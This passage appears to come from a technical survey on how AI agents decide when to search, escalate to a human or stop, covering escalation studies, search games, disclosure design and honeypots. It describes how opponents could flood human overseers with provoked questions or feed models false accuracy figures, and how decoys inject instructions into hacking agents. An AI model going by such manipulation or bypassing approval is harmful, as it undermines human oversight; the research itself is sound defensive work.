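In the counterexample, the manager is always available and one search settles whether a figure is in the records. Task A costs 4 per period of delay, and its figure is in the records with probability 0.75. Task B costs 1 per period, with probability 0.10. If these are the only two tasks, the manager should answer A first, for a total cost of 6.10 compared with 6.14 for answering B first. Now add task C, which costs 0.5 per period and whose figure is certainly not in the records. Answering B first becomes the better choice, at 7.36 compared with 7.65, because agent A searches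 while the manager answers B, and three times out of four it finds its figure and leaves the manager free for C. A score calculated for each task separately would rank A and B the same way in both cases, so it would give the wrong order in one of them.

Such reversals are rare. Among 3,942 random sets of three tasks, adding the third reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of cases and changed whom the manager should answer first in 0.8%. What matters more is to charge each question for the delay it causes. The Pairwise Coordination Policy that Wang and colleagues propose does this with problems small enough to solve exactly. If $V_i$ is the lowest expected cost of task $i$ with a human to itself, and $V_{ij}$ the lowest cost of tasks $i$ and $j$ sharing one, then

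$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j$$

is the price the two tasks pay for sharing. When neither can avoid asking and neither has other work, the price is the smaller of the two delay costs multiplied by the average wait. With delay costs of 4 and 1 and a manager available half the time, it is $1 \times 2 = 2$. The policy estimates the future cost of the whole set by adding up all the $V_i$ and all the $\Delta_{ij}$, and in each period it chooses the actions that minimise the immediate cost plus this estimate. If no search can succeed any more, it costs at most twice the optimum.

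Wang and colleagues compared it with simpler rules on 864 sets of three or four tasks for which they could also compute the optimum.

| Rule | Average excess over the optimal cost | Largest excess | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | |
| Price each task as if it had its own human | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
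| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

Most of the gain over the simple rules comes simply from weighing searches against questions, which the second rule in the table also does. The sharing prices add little with four tasks but more as the queue grows. In simulations with 48 tasks, they saved 12.1%, mainly because agents searched more and asked less.

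The researchers also ran the policies on procurement tasks in which the model gpt-6.1-sol read the documents and did the calculations. The model made no errors and rejected all 276 document packets that contained only decoys, such as drafts and superseded requirements. With a manager available a quarter of the time and searches costing 1.5 each, the pairwise policy saved an average of 11.2% compared with pricing each task alone. That average comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the saving varied widely between them, but the theory predicts a similar saving of 9.4%. When the manager was always available and searches cost 1.5, the two policies cost exactly the same. The policy decided when to ask the manager in all these runs, so they don't show when a language model would choose to ask.

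### When models choose to escalate

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on that choice. A model first predicted a recorded human decision, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer would prefer. It then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. It could not look for more evidence, so the experiment isolates the choice between acting and escalating.

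If a wrong action costs $R$ times as much as an escalation, acting with a probability $p$ of being right costs $(1-p)R$ on average, compared with 1 for escalating. The model should therefore escalate when

$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{R},$$

which is 75% for $R = 4$. To separate this threshold from a model's opinion of its own ability, the researchers supplied the accuracy themselves. A prompt might state that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

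That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. It was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted line was still above one half at 100% accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted the result. The prompts did not specify how harmful errors would be, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself, but a company that replaced one model with another could unintentionally change how often its staff get questions. These models are smaller or older than the leading ones of late 2026, whose thresholds may differ.

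When the prompt contained no accuracy figure, the models relied on their own estimates. The researchers inferred these estimates from how often each model escalated, and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold for acting. A model with a threshold of 75% that overrates its accuracy by ten points will act whenever its accuracy is above 65%.

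Telling models that errors cost four times as much as escalating helped only some of them. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0% of cases without the cost, 63.9% with it, and 78.8% when it could also reason at length before answering. For GPT-5-mini the figures were 64.7%, 75.8% and 87.1%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation brought it close to 100%, even on the film task, which was not in its training data. The fine-tuned model had learned to read the accuracy figure from the prompt and do the arithmetic. When the prompt left out that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. Its share of right choices then fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% at $R = 4$, where the exact figure matters most.

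### Handing over partway through

An agent can also notice during its work that it is likely to fail. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for a small model that can hand a task to a stronger one, and the calculation would be the same for a human expert. Let $B$ be the small model's current probability of ending with a correct answer, $s$ the stronger model's, $g$ the cost of handing over, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer and $d$ the cost of each of the $m$ steps left. Handing over costs $g + (1-s)L$ and finishing alone costs $md + (1-B)L$, so a model that had to choose now should hand over when

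$$B < s - \frac{g}{L} + \frac{md}{L}.$$

This rule doesn't account for what the next steps would reveal. In Shaikh's simulation, it sets the first threshold at 0.83, above the starting belief of 0.60, and hands over 62% of tasks after one step. The best rule, which Shaikh computes by working backwards from the last step, keeps the threshold below 0.1 until the end and then raises it to 0.75. Waiting one more step carries little penalty in this simulation, and the evidence soon separates good attempts from bad ones. The best rule hands over 40% of tasks, compared with 68% under the first rule, and gets 96.0% right, compared with 93.4%.

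Both rules depend on $B$ being accurate. Shaikh proves that, when the agent uses the threshold above, the excess cost from a wrong $B$ is at most $L$ times the average error in $B$. When 30% of the failing attempts in the simulation looked like successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model handed over fewer tasks.

Shaikh's test on real models was small. A 1.5-billion-parameter coding model attempted 257 programming tasks and could hand over to a 7-billion-parameter version. The belief came from how certain the small model was of each token it wrote, and the threshold stayed constant, so the test did not cover the backward calculation. With a threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through. Accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.7%, with slightly fewer tokens than the small model would have used alone. Deciding only after a complete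 attempt gave about the same accuracy as handing over partway, but took 41% more tokens than the small model alone. These comparisons count tokens from both models equally, which makes both methods look more efficient than they are.

The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one got wrong, so escalating those gained nothing. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) points out that escalation helps most on tasks of middling difficulty, since the small model can do the easy ones and neither model can do the hardest. An agent that escalates whatever looks hardest will therefore waste many of its requests. Deciding whether to escalate also costs money. One method samples ten answers from the small model and escalates when they disagree. If it escalates 30% of queries, it is cheaper than always using the large model only when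 the large model costs more than 14 times as much per answer. Similarly, an agent can spend more on deciding whether to ask a human than the question would have cost.

### Provoking needless questions

In Wang and colleagues' model, agents face missing records but no opponent. The model's congestion result still implies that an opponent could gain by making agents ask questions they would not otherwise need to ask. This is an inference from the model, and the figures below apply its formulas to a made-up case.

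Suppose five agents each need an answer from a manager who is available half the time, each period of delay costs 1 per task, and no search can help. The agents wait 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 periods on average, so the total delay cost is 30. If a supplier has removed the lead times from the records of five other purchases, five more agents must ask, and the total rises to 110. Doubling the number of questions more than triples the delay because each new question waits behind the others or makes them wait. The supplier needs no access to the manager or the original five agents, and an oblivious opponent can do this before any search begins. A supplier that keeps its current contract until the manager approves a replacement would profit from every period of delay.

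Answering the most urgent questions first protects the original five if the ones the opponent provoked are visibly less urgent, so the opponent would want its questions to look urgent. The pairwise policy can reduce the damage by sending agents back to the records before they ask, but only if a search can still succeed. If the figures are gone, those searches are wasted as well.

An opponent could also make an agent ask a human questions without changing the records. If a document persuades a model that its accuracy is 70%, and the model escalates below 75%, it will ask. The fine-tuned model in *Act or Escalate?* would be especially easy to steer because it takes the accuracy from the prompt. An inflated figure would instead suppress a question that the agent ought to ask, much as the misleading attempts did in Shaikh's simulation.

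The harm may go beyond delay. In the model, the number of questions affects neither the manager's availability nor the quality of the answers. But a manager who gets dozens of pointless questions might start to answer late or approve requests without reading them, which would help an opponent who wants a particular request approved.

Sometimes no answer comes, and the agent must either give up or go ahead without permission. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models, published in September 2026, covers this case by requiring a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal (2026) in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Under such a rule, an opponent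 who keeps the manager busy can still make the purchase fail, but cannot use the delay to get the agent to buy without approval.

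## Opponents who hide the target or plant traps

If a supplier has hidden the old order from the purchasing agent, the supplier controls the odds of finding it in a particular folder. Search games model this contest between a hider, who picks the location, and a searcher, who picks the sequence in which to look. *Studies in Search for a Conscious Evader* recounts that search theory began with the hunt for enemy submarines in the Second World War. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) traces the version with boxes to work by Bram in 1963. In that version, the hider is an oblivious opponent who wants to maximize the cost of the search.

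### Hiding in proportion to cost

Suppose the supplier puts the order in one of three folders, which cost $1, $2 and $3 to read, and the agent always recognises the order when it reads the right folder. If the agent reads the folders in a fixed sequence that the supplier knows, the supplier puts the order in the last folder and the agent pays $6 to find it.

The agent does better if the supplier hides the order at random, with equal probabilities. It then reads the cheapest folder first and pays $3.33 on average. But the supplier can make the expensive folders more likely. Its best choice is to hide in each folder with probability proportional to the cost of reading it, which here means 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Reading the cheapest folder first then costs

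$$\tfrac16\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot 3+\tfrac12\cdot 6=\tfrac{25}{6}\approx 4.17,$$

and reading the most expensive first costs $\tfrac12\cdot 3+\tfrac13\cdot 5+\tfrac16\cdot 6$, which is also 25/6. Every other sequence costs the same. If the agent swaps two neighbouring folders $i$ and $j$ so that $j$ comes first, it pays an extra $c_j$ when the order is in $i$ and saves $c_i$ when it is in $j$. These effects cancel when $p_i c_j = p_j c_i$, which is true whenever the probabilities are proportional to the costs. For any number of boxes with total cost $C$, the expected cost is

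$$\frac{C^2+\sum_i c_i^2}{2C}.$$

The searcher can hold the cost to this amount wherever the target is by picking her first box with probability proportional to its cost and then continuing through the list in a fixed circular sequence. In the example, the agent reads the folders in the sequence 1-2-3 with probability 1/6, 2-3-1 with probability 1/3 and 3-1-2 with probability 1/2. An order in the $1 folder then costs $1, $6 or $4 to find, for an average of 25/6, and the averages for the other two folders are the same. If all boxes cost the same, Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023) show in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* that the searcher can simply toss a coin to decide whether to go through the list forwards or backwards.

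If the agent needs two orders and the supplier must hide them in different folders, the supplier should choose each pair of folders with probability proportional to the product of their search costs. Finding both orders then costs the agent $5.45 on average. Lidbetter reports that the searcher gains nothing in this game by changing her plan after finding the first target. But if the hider can move the remaining target during the search, a searcher who can't change her plan will generally pay more than one who can.

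### Giving up on a hidden target

In these games the target always exists and the searcher never quits. To add that decision, suppose that the order exists with probability $\pi$, finding it is worth $10, and the outside option is worth nothing. A full search costs 25/6 on average if the order exists and 6 if it doesn't, so the agent nets

$$10\pi-\tfrac{25}{6}\pi-6(1-\pi)=\tfrac{71}{6}\pi-6,$$

which is positive when $\pi$ exceeds 36/71, or about 0.51.

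The agent should read either all the folders or none. Each empty folder makes it less likely that the order exists, but also leaves fewer places where it could be. When the supplier hides in proportion to cost, the second effect is stronger. After the agent has spent $s$ on empty folders, its chance of success per dollar in any remaining folder is $\pi/(C-\pi s)$, which rises with $s$. Suppose $\pi = 0.55$. The $1 folder contains the order with probability 9%, so reading it alone loses money on average. If the two cheaper folders turn out to be empty, the last one contains the order with probability 38%, and reading it for $3 makes money on average. One-step look-ahead again stops too soon, because it would not let the agent start unless $\pi$ exceeded 0.6.

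Careful hiding can therefore prevent a search altogether. If the supplier hid the order in each folder with equal probability, the $1 folder would be worth reading whenever $\pi$ exceeded 0.3. Hiding in proportion to cost raises the threshold to 0.51, and no other way of hiding raises it further, because the agent's randomised search costs 25/6 wherever the order is. A supplier that can also delete the order can prevent the search more simply, by deleting it often enough to push $\pi$ below the threshold. In Auster and Che's regret model, Nature also uses a single hidden prize against the searcher.

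### Targets the searcher can overlook

The supplier might also disguise the order, so that the agent can read the right folder and miss it. As before, $\alpha$ is the probability that one look finds the target if it is there. If $\alpha$ is the same for every box, hiding in proportion to cost is still best. A full round of failures leaves the relative odds of the boxes where they started, so the searcher simply begins another round. Bui and colleagues proved that the expected cost is

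$$\frac{C}{\alpha}-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i<j}c_i c_j,$$

which is about $10.17 for the three folders when $\alpha = 0.5$.

If the target may not exist, the agent should decide once per round whether to quit. Suppose the order is worth $20 and has a 90% chance of existing. Each failed round halves the odds that it exists, so the probability falls to 82%, 69% and then 53%. Another round is worth its cost only if the probability is above about 55%, so the agent should give up after three rounds. Stopping partway through a round is never best, for the same reason that the agent should not stop partway through the folders when it can't overlook the order.

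The possibility of overlooking a target can also remove the need to randomise. Bui and colleagues describe a result by Ruckle for boxes of equal cost and $\alpha = 0.5$. The searcher checks the boxes once from last to first, then repeatedly from first to last. The expected cost is the same wherever the target is, and no randomised plan has a better guarantee, so a hider gains nothing by knowing the whole sequence. With two boxes and $\alpha$ of at least 0.8, no fixed sequence achieves this, because the first look is so likely to find a target in the box it checks that the hider does better to use the other box.

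When $\alpha$ differs between boxes, the game is much harder to solve. The natural approach for the hider is to make each box's probability proportional to $c_i/\alpha_i$, so that every first look is equally attractive. In an example from Lidbetter's review, two boxes cost 1 each to search, and a look finds the target with probability 1/2 if it is in box 1 and 15/16 if it is in box 2. The natural approach puts the target in box 1 with probability 65%, but the best probability is 79%. The hider loses little by using the natural approach, since it gives the searcher an expected cost of 2.46, compared with 2.49 under the best one.

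Even with two boxes that take equal effort to search, the natural approach can be optimal in one case and fail in a very similar one. Suppose the chance of missing the target $k$ times in a row in one box equals the chance of missing it $k+1$ times in a row in the other. Roberts and Gittins showed in 1978 that the approach is then optimal only for $k$ up to 12. *A Classical Search Game in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson, Lin and Glazebrook, 2021) proved that both players always have optimal strategies and that the searcher never needs to randomise among more search sequences than there are boxes. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson and Lin, 2023) gave an algorithm that calculates these strategies as accurately as computing power allows. Exact solutions are still rare and limited to small games. For example, *An Exact Solution of the Two-Ball Multi-Look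 Search Game with Three Boxes* (2026) deals with two targets in three boxes.

If the opponent can move the target after every failed look, the search costs more but is easier to analyse. Clarkson and Lin credit Norris with showing in 1962 that the expected cost is $\sum_i c_i/\alpha_i$. The hider can choose a new box after each look with the same probabilities, so the searcher learns nothing from a failed look. For the three folders with $\alpha = 0.5$, the expected cost rises from $10.17 to $12. An order worth $11 would be worth looking for if the supplier had hidden it last year and left it there, but not if the supplier could keep moving it.

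### Traps that destroy what the agent has collected

So far, an agent that looked in the wrong place has lost only the fee for looking. Lidbetter and Lin (2020), in *A Search Game on a Hypergraph with Booby Traps*, study an opponent who plants traps. Each box holds a reward and is free to open, but if the searcher opens a trapped box, the search ends and she loses everything she has collected. One of their examples is a computer that runs a series of programs, some of which contain a bug that crashes the machine and wipes its data.

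Take $n$ boxes that each hold a reward of 1, one of which has a trap. The hider's best choice is to place the trap at random. If the searcher opens $m$ boxes, she avoids the trap with probability $(n-m)/n$ and then keeps $m$, so her average haul is

$$\frac{m(n-m)}{n}.$$

If $n$ is even, her average payoff is largest, at $n/4$, when she opens half the boxes. With ten boxes, she opens five and averages 2.5. If she chooses the five at random, she gets this average wherever the trap is.

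Deciding one box at a time gives the same answer. After four safe boxes out of ten, six are left. The next box adds 1 with probability 5/6 and loses 4 with probability 1/6, so on average it gains slightly more than it loses. After five safe boxes, the next adds 1 with probability 4/5 and loses 5 with probability 1/5, so the expected loss is larger and she should stop.

This stopping rule depends on the risk of a trap, whereas the earlier ones depended on the cost of searching. Pandora stops when no closed box is worth its fee, and the rewards she has already found are safe. Here the boxes are free and each safe one holds the same reward, but with every safe box opened, the searcher has more to lose and the next box is more likely to hold the trap. Unlike a sunk cost, the rewards already collected affect the decision to stop, because opening another box puts them at risk. If each box also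 cost 0.2 to open, the searcher would have to consider both the fee and the risk, and would stop after four boxes.

With more traps, she should stop sooner. For $k$ traps among $n$ equal boxes, the best number to open is $(n-k)/(k+1)$, rounded up. With ten boxes:

| Traps | Boxes to open | Average haul |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |

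In a large search, the limit depends on the share of boxes with traps and hardly at all on the number of boxes. If one box in ten has a trap, the searcher should stop after opening nine, whether there are a thousand boxes or a million. As in the archive search, the best rule is a step budget, because the results are all the same until the search ends.

With unequal rewards and one trap, the hider places the trap in each box with probability proportional to that box's reward. The searcher divides the boxes into two groups whose total rewards are as close as possible, then opens all of one group. If the rewards are 60, 30 and 10, the groups are worth 60 and 40. She opens the first with probability 0.4 and the second with 0.6, which earns her 24 on average wherever the trap is. Finding the most even division is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large set of rewards, though some algorithms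 work well in practice. Lidbetter and Lin also solved the case of four boxes and two traps, and concluded that a simple general formula is unlikely.

Lidbetter and Lin (2024), in *A Booby Trap Game*, replace the boxes with a continuous area, such as a field with landmines. If the searcher can take any part of it, she should take a share of $1/(k+1)$ when there are $k$ traps, and she can secure as close as she likes to

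$$\frac{k^k}{(k+1)^{k+1}}$$

of the total. That is a quarter for one trap and about 15% for two. If she must take a single unbroken stretch of a line or circle, she should take only $1/(2k)$ of it, and she averages $1/(4k)$. With two traps, that is 12.5%. She does worse because the hider can space the traps evenly, so that every long stretch contains one. On networks shaped like trees, they found strategies for one trap that come within 8% of the best possible result.

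### When the agent keeps what it has won

An agent loses much less to a trap if it saves its results as it goes. *Quiz Show Games* (Yao, Lidbetter and Baykal-Gürsoy, 2026) studies a game of this kind, in which a contestant knows her chance of answering each question correctly. She keeps the main prize for every question she gets right, and her first wrong answer earns a consolation prize and ends the game. The host divides the prize money among the questions to pay her as little as possible.

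The contestant in this game has no reason to quit, because answering is free and another question can add to her winnings but can't reduce them. She only has to choose the order of the questions. Whether to quit would matter only if answering cost something or put her earlier prizes at risk.

The order still matters because she can't win the remaining prizes after a wrong answer. Suppose there is one prize of 100 and no consolation money, and she answers question A correctly with probability 0.5 and question B with probability 0.8. The host should put the prize on A with probability 0.8, and she should answer A first with probability 0.8. She then wins 48 on average.

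Yao and colleagues solved two other versions completely. If the consolation prizes are fixed and the host divides only the main prize money, the contestant may do best to start with the questions that have the largest consolation prizes, because she loses least if she gets those wrong, and then randomise the order of the rest. If the host can divide a single pot freely between main and consolation prizes, he should put each question's money on the less likely outcome. They only partly solved the version in which both pots have fixed sizes, because their formula applies when the main pot is large enough compared with the consolation pot. With three questions and success chances of 20%, 40% and 90%, the main pot must be more than 5.5 times the size of the consolation pot.

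### If the number of traps is unknown

Lidbetter and Lin assume that the searcher knows how many traps there are and what each box is worth. A real agent may know neither, and a wrong trap count can substantially reduce its average reward. If an agent believes that one of ten boxes has a trap when three do, it opens five boxes and averages 0.42, less than half of what it would average with the right count. If it believes there are three traps when there is only one, it stops after two boxes and averages 1.6 instead of 2.5. An opponent who can influence this belief may not need any traps. If it convinces the agent that five of the ten boxes have traps, the agent opens one box and leaves. An opponent can also use decoys to mislead the agent about what a box is worth, so that it takes a risk for a reward that isn't there.

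## False signals about what an option is worth

The purchasing agent decides which supplier to look at, and when to stop looking, based on what it expects each one to be worth. An opponent who can change those expectations can influence the search without hiding options or setting traps. A supplier can change them without lying, by choosing how much its product page reveals.

### Truthful pages that reveal only part of the value

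Suppose two suppliers each sell a part that is worth 100 to the manager with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, because it doesn't fit the machine. The agent has to pay 10 to read a supplier's page before it can buy there, and its outside option is worth nothing. Each supplier chooses in advance a policy for what its page will show, and the agent knows both policies.

| What the page shows | Chance of good news | Expected value after good news | Reservation value |
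|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the part fits | 50% | 100 | 80 |
| The result of a lax test that every good part and half the bad ones pass | 75% | 67 | 53 |
| Nothing about the fit | 100% | 50 | 40 |

The reservation values come from the formula for a two-outcome box, $u - c/p$, where $u$ is the expected value after good news and $p$ is the chance of good news.

The policies affect both the order of the search and when it ends. If both suppliers publish the lax test, the agent picks one at random and buys there 75% of the time, because a part that passes has an expected value of 67, which is more than the other supplier's reservation value of 53. Each supplier makes the sale 47% of the time. If one of them switches to showing whether the part fits, the agent reads that page first and stops there half the time. That supplier's chance of a sale rises to 50%, its rival's falls to 37.5%, and the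 agent's average net payoff rises from 50 to 60.

*Competitive Information Design for Pandora's Box* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2023) proves that fuller disclosure never lowers a box's reservation value and never hurts the searcher. The second result is not obvious, because a poor box that reveals more can move up the queue and delay her. The proof uses the capped value from the argument about the investor who pays Pandora's fees. However much inspection reveals, a box's average capped value equals its mean value minus the fee (40 in every row of the table). Disclosure only spreads the capped value out. Because the searcher ends up with the highest capped value among several boxes, this spread can raise her average payoff but can't lower it.

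This limits the damage from selective disclosure. Even if both pages show nothing, the agent nets 40 on average by buying from either supplier. The limit holds only if the pages are truthful and the agent knows how selective they are.

Competition can push suppliers to reveal more. Ding and colleagues proved that if identical suppliers all use the same policy and none would gain by switching, that policy must give the highest possible reservation value, because every supplier wants the agent to read its page early. Suppliers can still be vague about values above the reservation value, since the agent will buy once it knows the value is that high.

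For example, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and two suppliers compete, full disclosure is an equilibrium at any inspection cost. With a cost of 8, the agent nets 52.8 on average, compared with 42 if the pages revealed nothing. For other continuous distributions, full disclosure becomes an equilibrium once there are enough suppliers. A product of middling value rarely beats many rivals, so a supplier does better with a page that sometimes reveals a very high value. A higher inspection cost also favours disclosure because it lowers the reservation value, which narrows the range in which a supplier could gain by revealing less.

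However, competition does not always make suppliers reveal information. If both suppliers in the first example show whether their parts fit, each sells 37.5% of the time. A supplier that switched to showing nothing would sell 50% of the time, because the agent would buy from it, without learning anything more, whenever the other part didn't fit. Ding and colleagues give an example with continuous values in which the same incentive rules out an equilibrium of this kind.

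### Advertisements before the search

A supplier can also send information before the agent inspects anything. *Algorithmic Information Design for Searchers with Uncertain Alternatives* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyses truthful advertisements sent at this stage. An advertisement changes the odds the buyer uses to calculate the reservation value, and inspection then shows her exactly what the product is worth.

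In this setting a supplier can sell a product that is worth less than the cost of inspecting it. Suppose inspection costs 10 and a part is equally likely to be worth 8 or 40. If the advertisement reveals the part's value, the agent ignores a part worth 8, because inspecting it costs more than that. If the advertisement is the same for both, the part has a reservation value of $40 - 10/0.5 = 20$, and an agent with no better option inspects it. The agent then buys the part even if it turns out to be worth 8, because it has already paid the inspection fee and 8 is better than nothing. It loses 2 in that case, including the fee, but still nets 14 on average.

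Blurring can also lose the supplier a sale. If the agent knew that a part was worth 40, the part's reservation value would be 30, but the vague advertisement lowers it to 20. If a rival's part were certain to net the agent 25, the supplier would lose a sale that it could have won by stating what its part was worth.

Because of this trade-off, Du and colleagues found an equilibrium between two sellers in which each reveals the clearly good and clearly poor matches and blurs those in between. In some cases the blurred range includes even the best matches. Their proof assumes that higher values are at least as common as lower ones and that inspection costs more than the lowest value. They also give an algorithm that calculates a nearly optimal advertisement for a seller who knows what the buyer's alternatives look like, so an opponent could optimise its advertising even where no formula exists.

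### One fake offer at the start

An opponent who can invent offers can do more damage, especially to an agent that judges each offer by comparing it with earlier ones. The standard model of this kind of search is the secretary problem. A known number of offers arrive one at a time in random order, and the agent must accept or reject each before it sees the next. It wants the best offer but doesn't know in advance how large the offers will be.

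The usual solution is to reject the first $1/e$ of the offers, about 37%, and then accept the first one that beats everything so far. To see where this fraction comes from, suppose there are many offers and the agent only watches for a fraction $x$ of the time. If the best offer arrives at a later time $t$, the agent gets it as long as the best of the earlier offers came during the watching period, which has probability $x/t$. Averaging over all arrival times gives a success rate of

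$$\int_x^1 \frac{x}{t}\,dt = -x\ln x,$$

which is highest at $x = 1/e$, where the agent gets the best offer 37% of the time.

Bradac, Gupta and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust Algorithms for the Secretary Problem* that one large bid at the beginning defeats this rule. Suppose a house seller expects 20 offers, rejects the first seven, and then accepts the first offer that beats all of those. The genuine offers are all around \$400,000, but an opponent opens with \$2 million. The seller automatically rejects that offer and the next six, then rejects the last 13 because none of them beats \$2 million. The opponent doesn't need to know the genuine offers, only a figure safely above them, and risks little because the seller never accepts an offer this early.

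Bradac and colleagues study a version they call the Byzantine secretary problem, after computer scientists' term for components that may behave arbitrarily. The opponent chooses the size of every offer and the arrival times of the rogue ones. It is oblivious, meaning that it makes these choices before the genuine offers are assigned random arrival times. The agent sees the size and time of each offer, but not whether it is rogue. The agent receives the stated amount even if it accepts a rogue offer, so the opponent can do harm only by distorting the agent's standard of comparison.

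No rule can guarantee a good share of the best genuine offer in this model. The opponent can send rogue offers of 1, 100 and 10,000 before a single genuine offer of 1,000,000, and the agent can't tell whether the last offer is genuine or another step in the rogue sequence. Bradac and colleagues therefore measure rules against the second-largest genuine offer. If there are two large genuine offers, the agent can use one as a standard for recognising the other.

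A simple rule is to watch for the first half of the time and then accept the first offer that beats everything seen in that half. With probability 1/4, the second-largest genuine offer arrives in the first half and the largest in the second. In that case, the agent accepts something at least as good as the second-largest, unless a rogue offer at least that large also arrived in the first half. The opponent can exploit this exception, but if it sends many large offers, an agent that sometimes accepts an offer at random will do well. The full algorithm divides the time into intervals and keeps refining its estimate of the second-largest genuine offer.

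The algorithm's average payoff is at least $1/(\log^* n)^2$ times the second-largest genuine offer, even if all but two of the offers are rogue. The term $\log^* n$ is the number of times one must take the logarithm of $n$ before the result is at most 1. For 65,536 offers it is 4, so the algorithm guarantees about a sixteenth of the second-largest genuine offer. Choosing at random would guarantee only about 1/33,000 of it.

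An agent that may accept many offers can do much better than a sixteenth, because a few rogue offers spoil only a few of its choices. If the number it may accept is large enough relative to $\log n$, it can get nearly as much as the best selection of genuine offers excluding the largest one.

### Offers that may be empty

A supplier that exaggerates its offer usually won't deliver what it promised. *Byzantine Game Theory* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) studies boxes that each have a value written on them. An opponent empties a known number of the boxes, and the rest contain exactly what is written. The opponent knows the agent's rule when choosing which boxes to empty, but can't see the agent's random draw. In the simplest case, the agent picks one box and keeps its contents.

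Suppose two suppliers report values of 10 and 9, and an opponent chooses which report is fake. If the agent always picks the 10, the opponent makes that report the fake one and the agent gets nothing. The same happens if it always picks the 9. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide, it gets at least 4.50 on average, which is its average payoff when the 10 is fake.

It can do slightly better by choosing the 10 with some other probability $p$. If the 9 is fake, the agent averages $10p$, and if the 10 is fake, it averages $9(1-p)$. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal:

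$$10p = 9(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{9}{19}, \qquad 10p = \frac{90}{19} \approx 4.74.$$

The agent chooses the box with the higher report less often because the opponent prefers to empty whichever box contributes more to the agent's average payoff. A box's contribution is its value multiplied by the probability that the agent picks it. If the agent picked both boxes equally often, the box with 10 would contribute more and the opponent would empty it. Picking that box a little less often makes the two contributions equal, so the opponent gains nothing by emptying one rather than the other.

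For more boxes, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer proved that the best rule has the same form. The agent ignores all but the $i$ highest reports and chooses among those with probability proportional to $1/v$, where $v$ is the reported value. If $t$ boxes are empty, it is guaranteed an average of

$$\frac{i-t}{\frac{1}{v_1}+\dots+\frac{1}{v_i}}.$$

The paper's example has four boxes, one of them empty, with reported values of 8, 7, 5 and 4. The guarantee is 3.73 with the top two boxes, 4.27 with the top three and 4.18 with all four, so the agent should leave out the box reported as 4. The formula implies that adding the next box raises the guarantee only if its reported value is higher than the guarantee without it. The 5 meets this condition because it is higher than 3.73, but the 4 is lower than 4.27.

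This maxmin rule also copes well with wild exaggeration. If the reports are 1,000 and 9, the agent picks the 1,000 less than 1% of the time and is guaranteed 8.92. A huge fake is therefore almost harmless here, though it ruins the house seller who follows the $1/e$ rule. The disadvantage is that the agent also nearly always misses a genuine 1,000.

The agent in this problem chooses only once. It would be much safer if it could pay to open a box and move on if the box was empty. With a fee of 1 per box, it could open the 10 first and then, if that was empty, the 9. Its worst result would be $9 - 2 = 7$, compared with a guaranteed average of 3.74 if it paid the same fee but could open only one box. Inspection therefore protects the agent against false reports, as long as the fee is small and the opponent can't forge what the agent finds inside.

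### Decoys for hacking agents

Defenders of computer systems also plant false signals of value, and several recent experiments measured how AI agents respond. The searching agent in these experiments is an attacker looking for a weakness, and its opponent is the defender. One such false signal is a honeypot, a decoy system that looks worth attacking but contains nothing of value. A honeypot can warn the defender of an intruder, reveal the intruder's methods and use up the intruder's time and money.

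Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyval*, had language models imitate 16 web applications and sent hacking agents to attack these decoys. Each agent had a specific goal that it could not achieve on a decoy. The researchers told the agents to give up if they realised they could not succeed, and the agents could report a suspected honeypot and leave. Each run had a \$10 budget and a limit on steps or time. For comparison, the researchers built simpler decoys that answered by fixed rules.

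| Decoy | Average requests from the attacker | Attacker's cost divided by decoy's cost | Runs in which the attacker reported a honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 30.7 | | Most |
| Language model | 78.5 | 3.5 | 24% |
| Language model told to insist that the application can't be hacked | 101.9 | 3.4 | 45% |
| Language model told to slip the attacker new instructions | 49.1 | 4.6 | 50% |

Attackers sent about 2.6 times as many requests to the standard language-model decoys as to the fixed-rule ones. Against these language-model decoys, attackers spent on average 3.5 times as much as the defender, though those running on a cheap model spent less than some of the decoys cost to run.

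The average number of requests rose by 30% when decoys were presented as secure. This is surprising because an attacker that believed the claim should have given up sooner, since its chance of success would have seemed lower. The experiment doesn't explain the increase. These decoys were also recognizable as decoys more often, so a defender has to choose between keeping an attacker busy and staying undetected.

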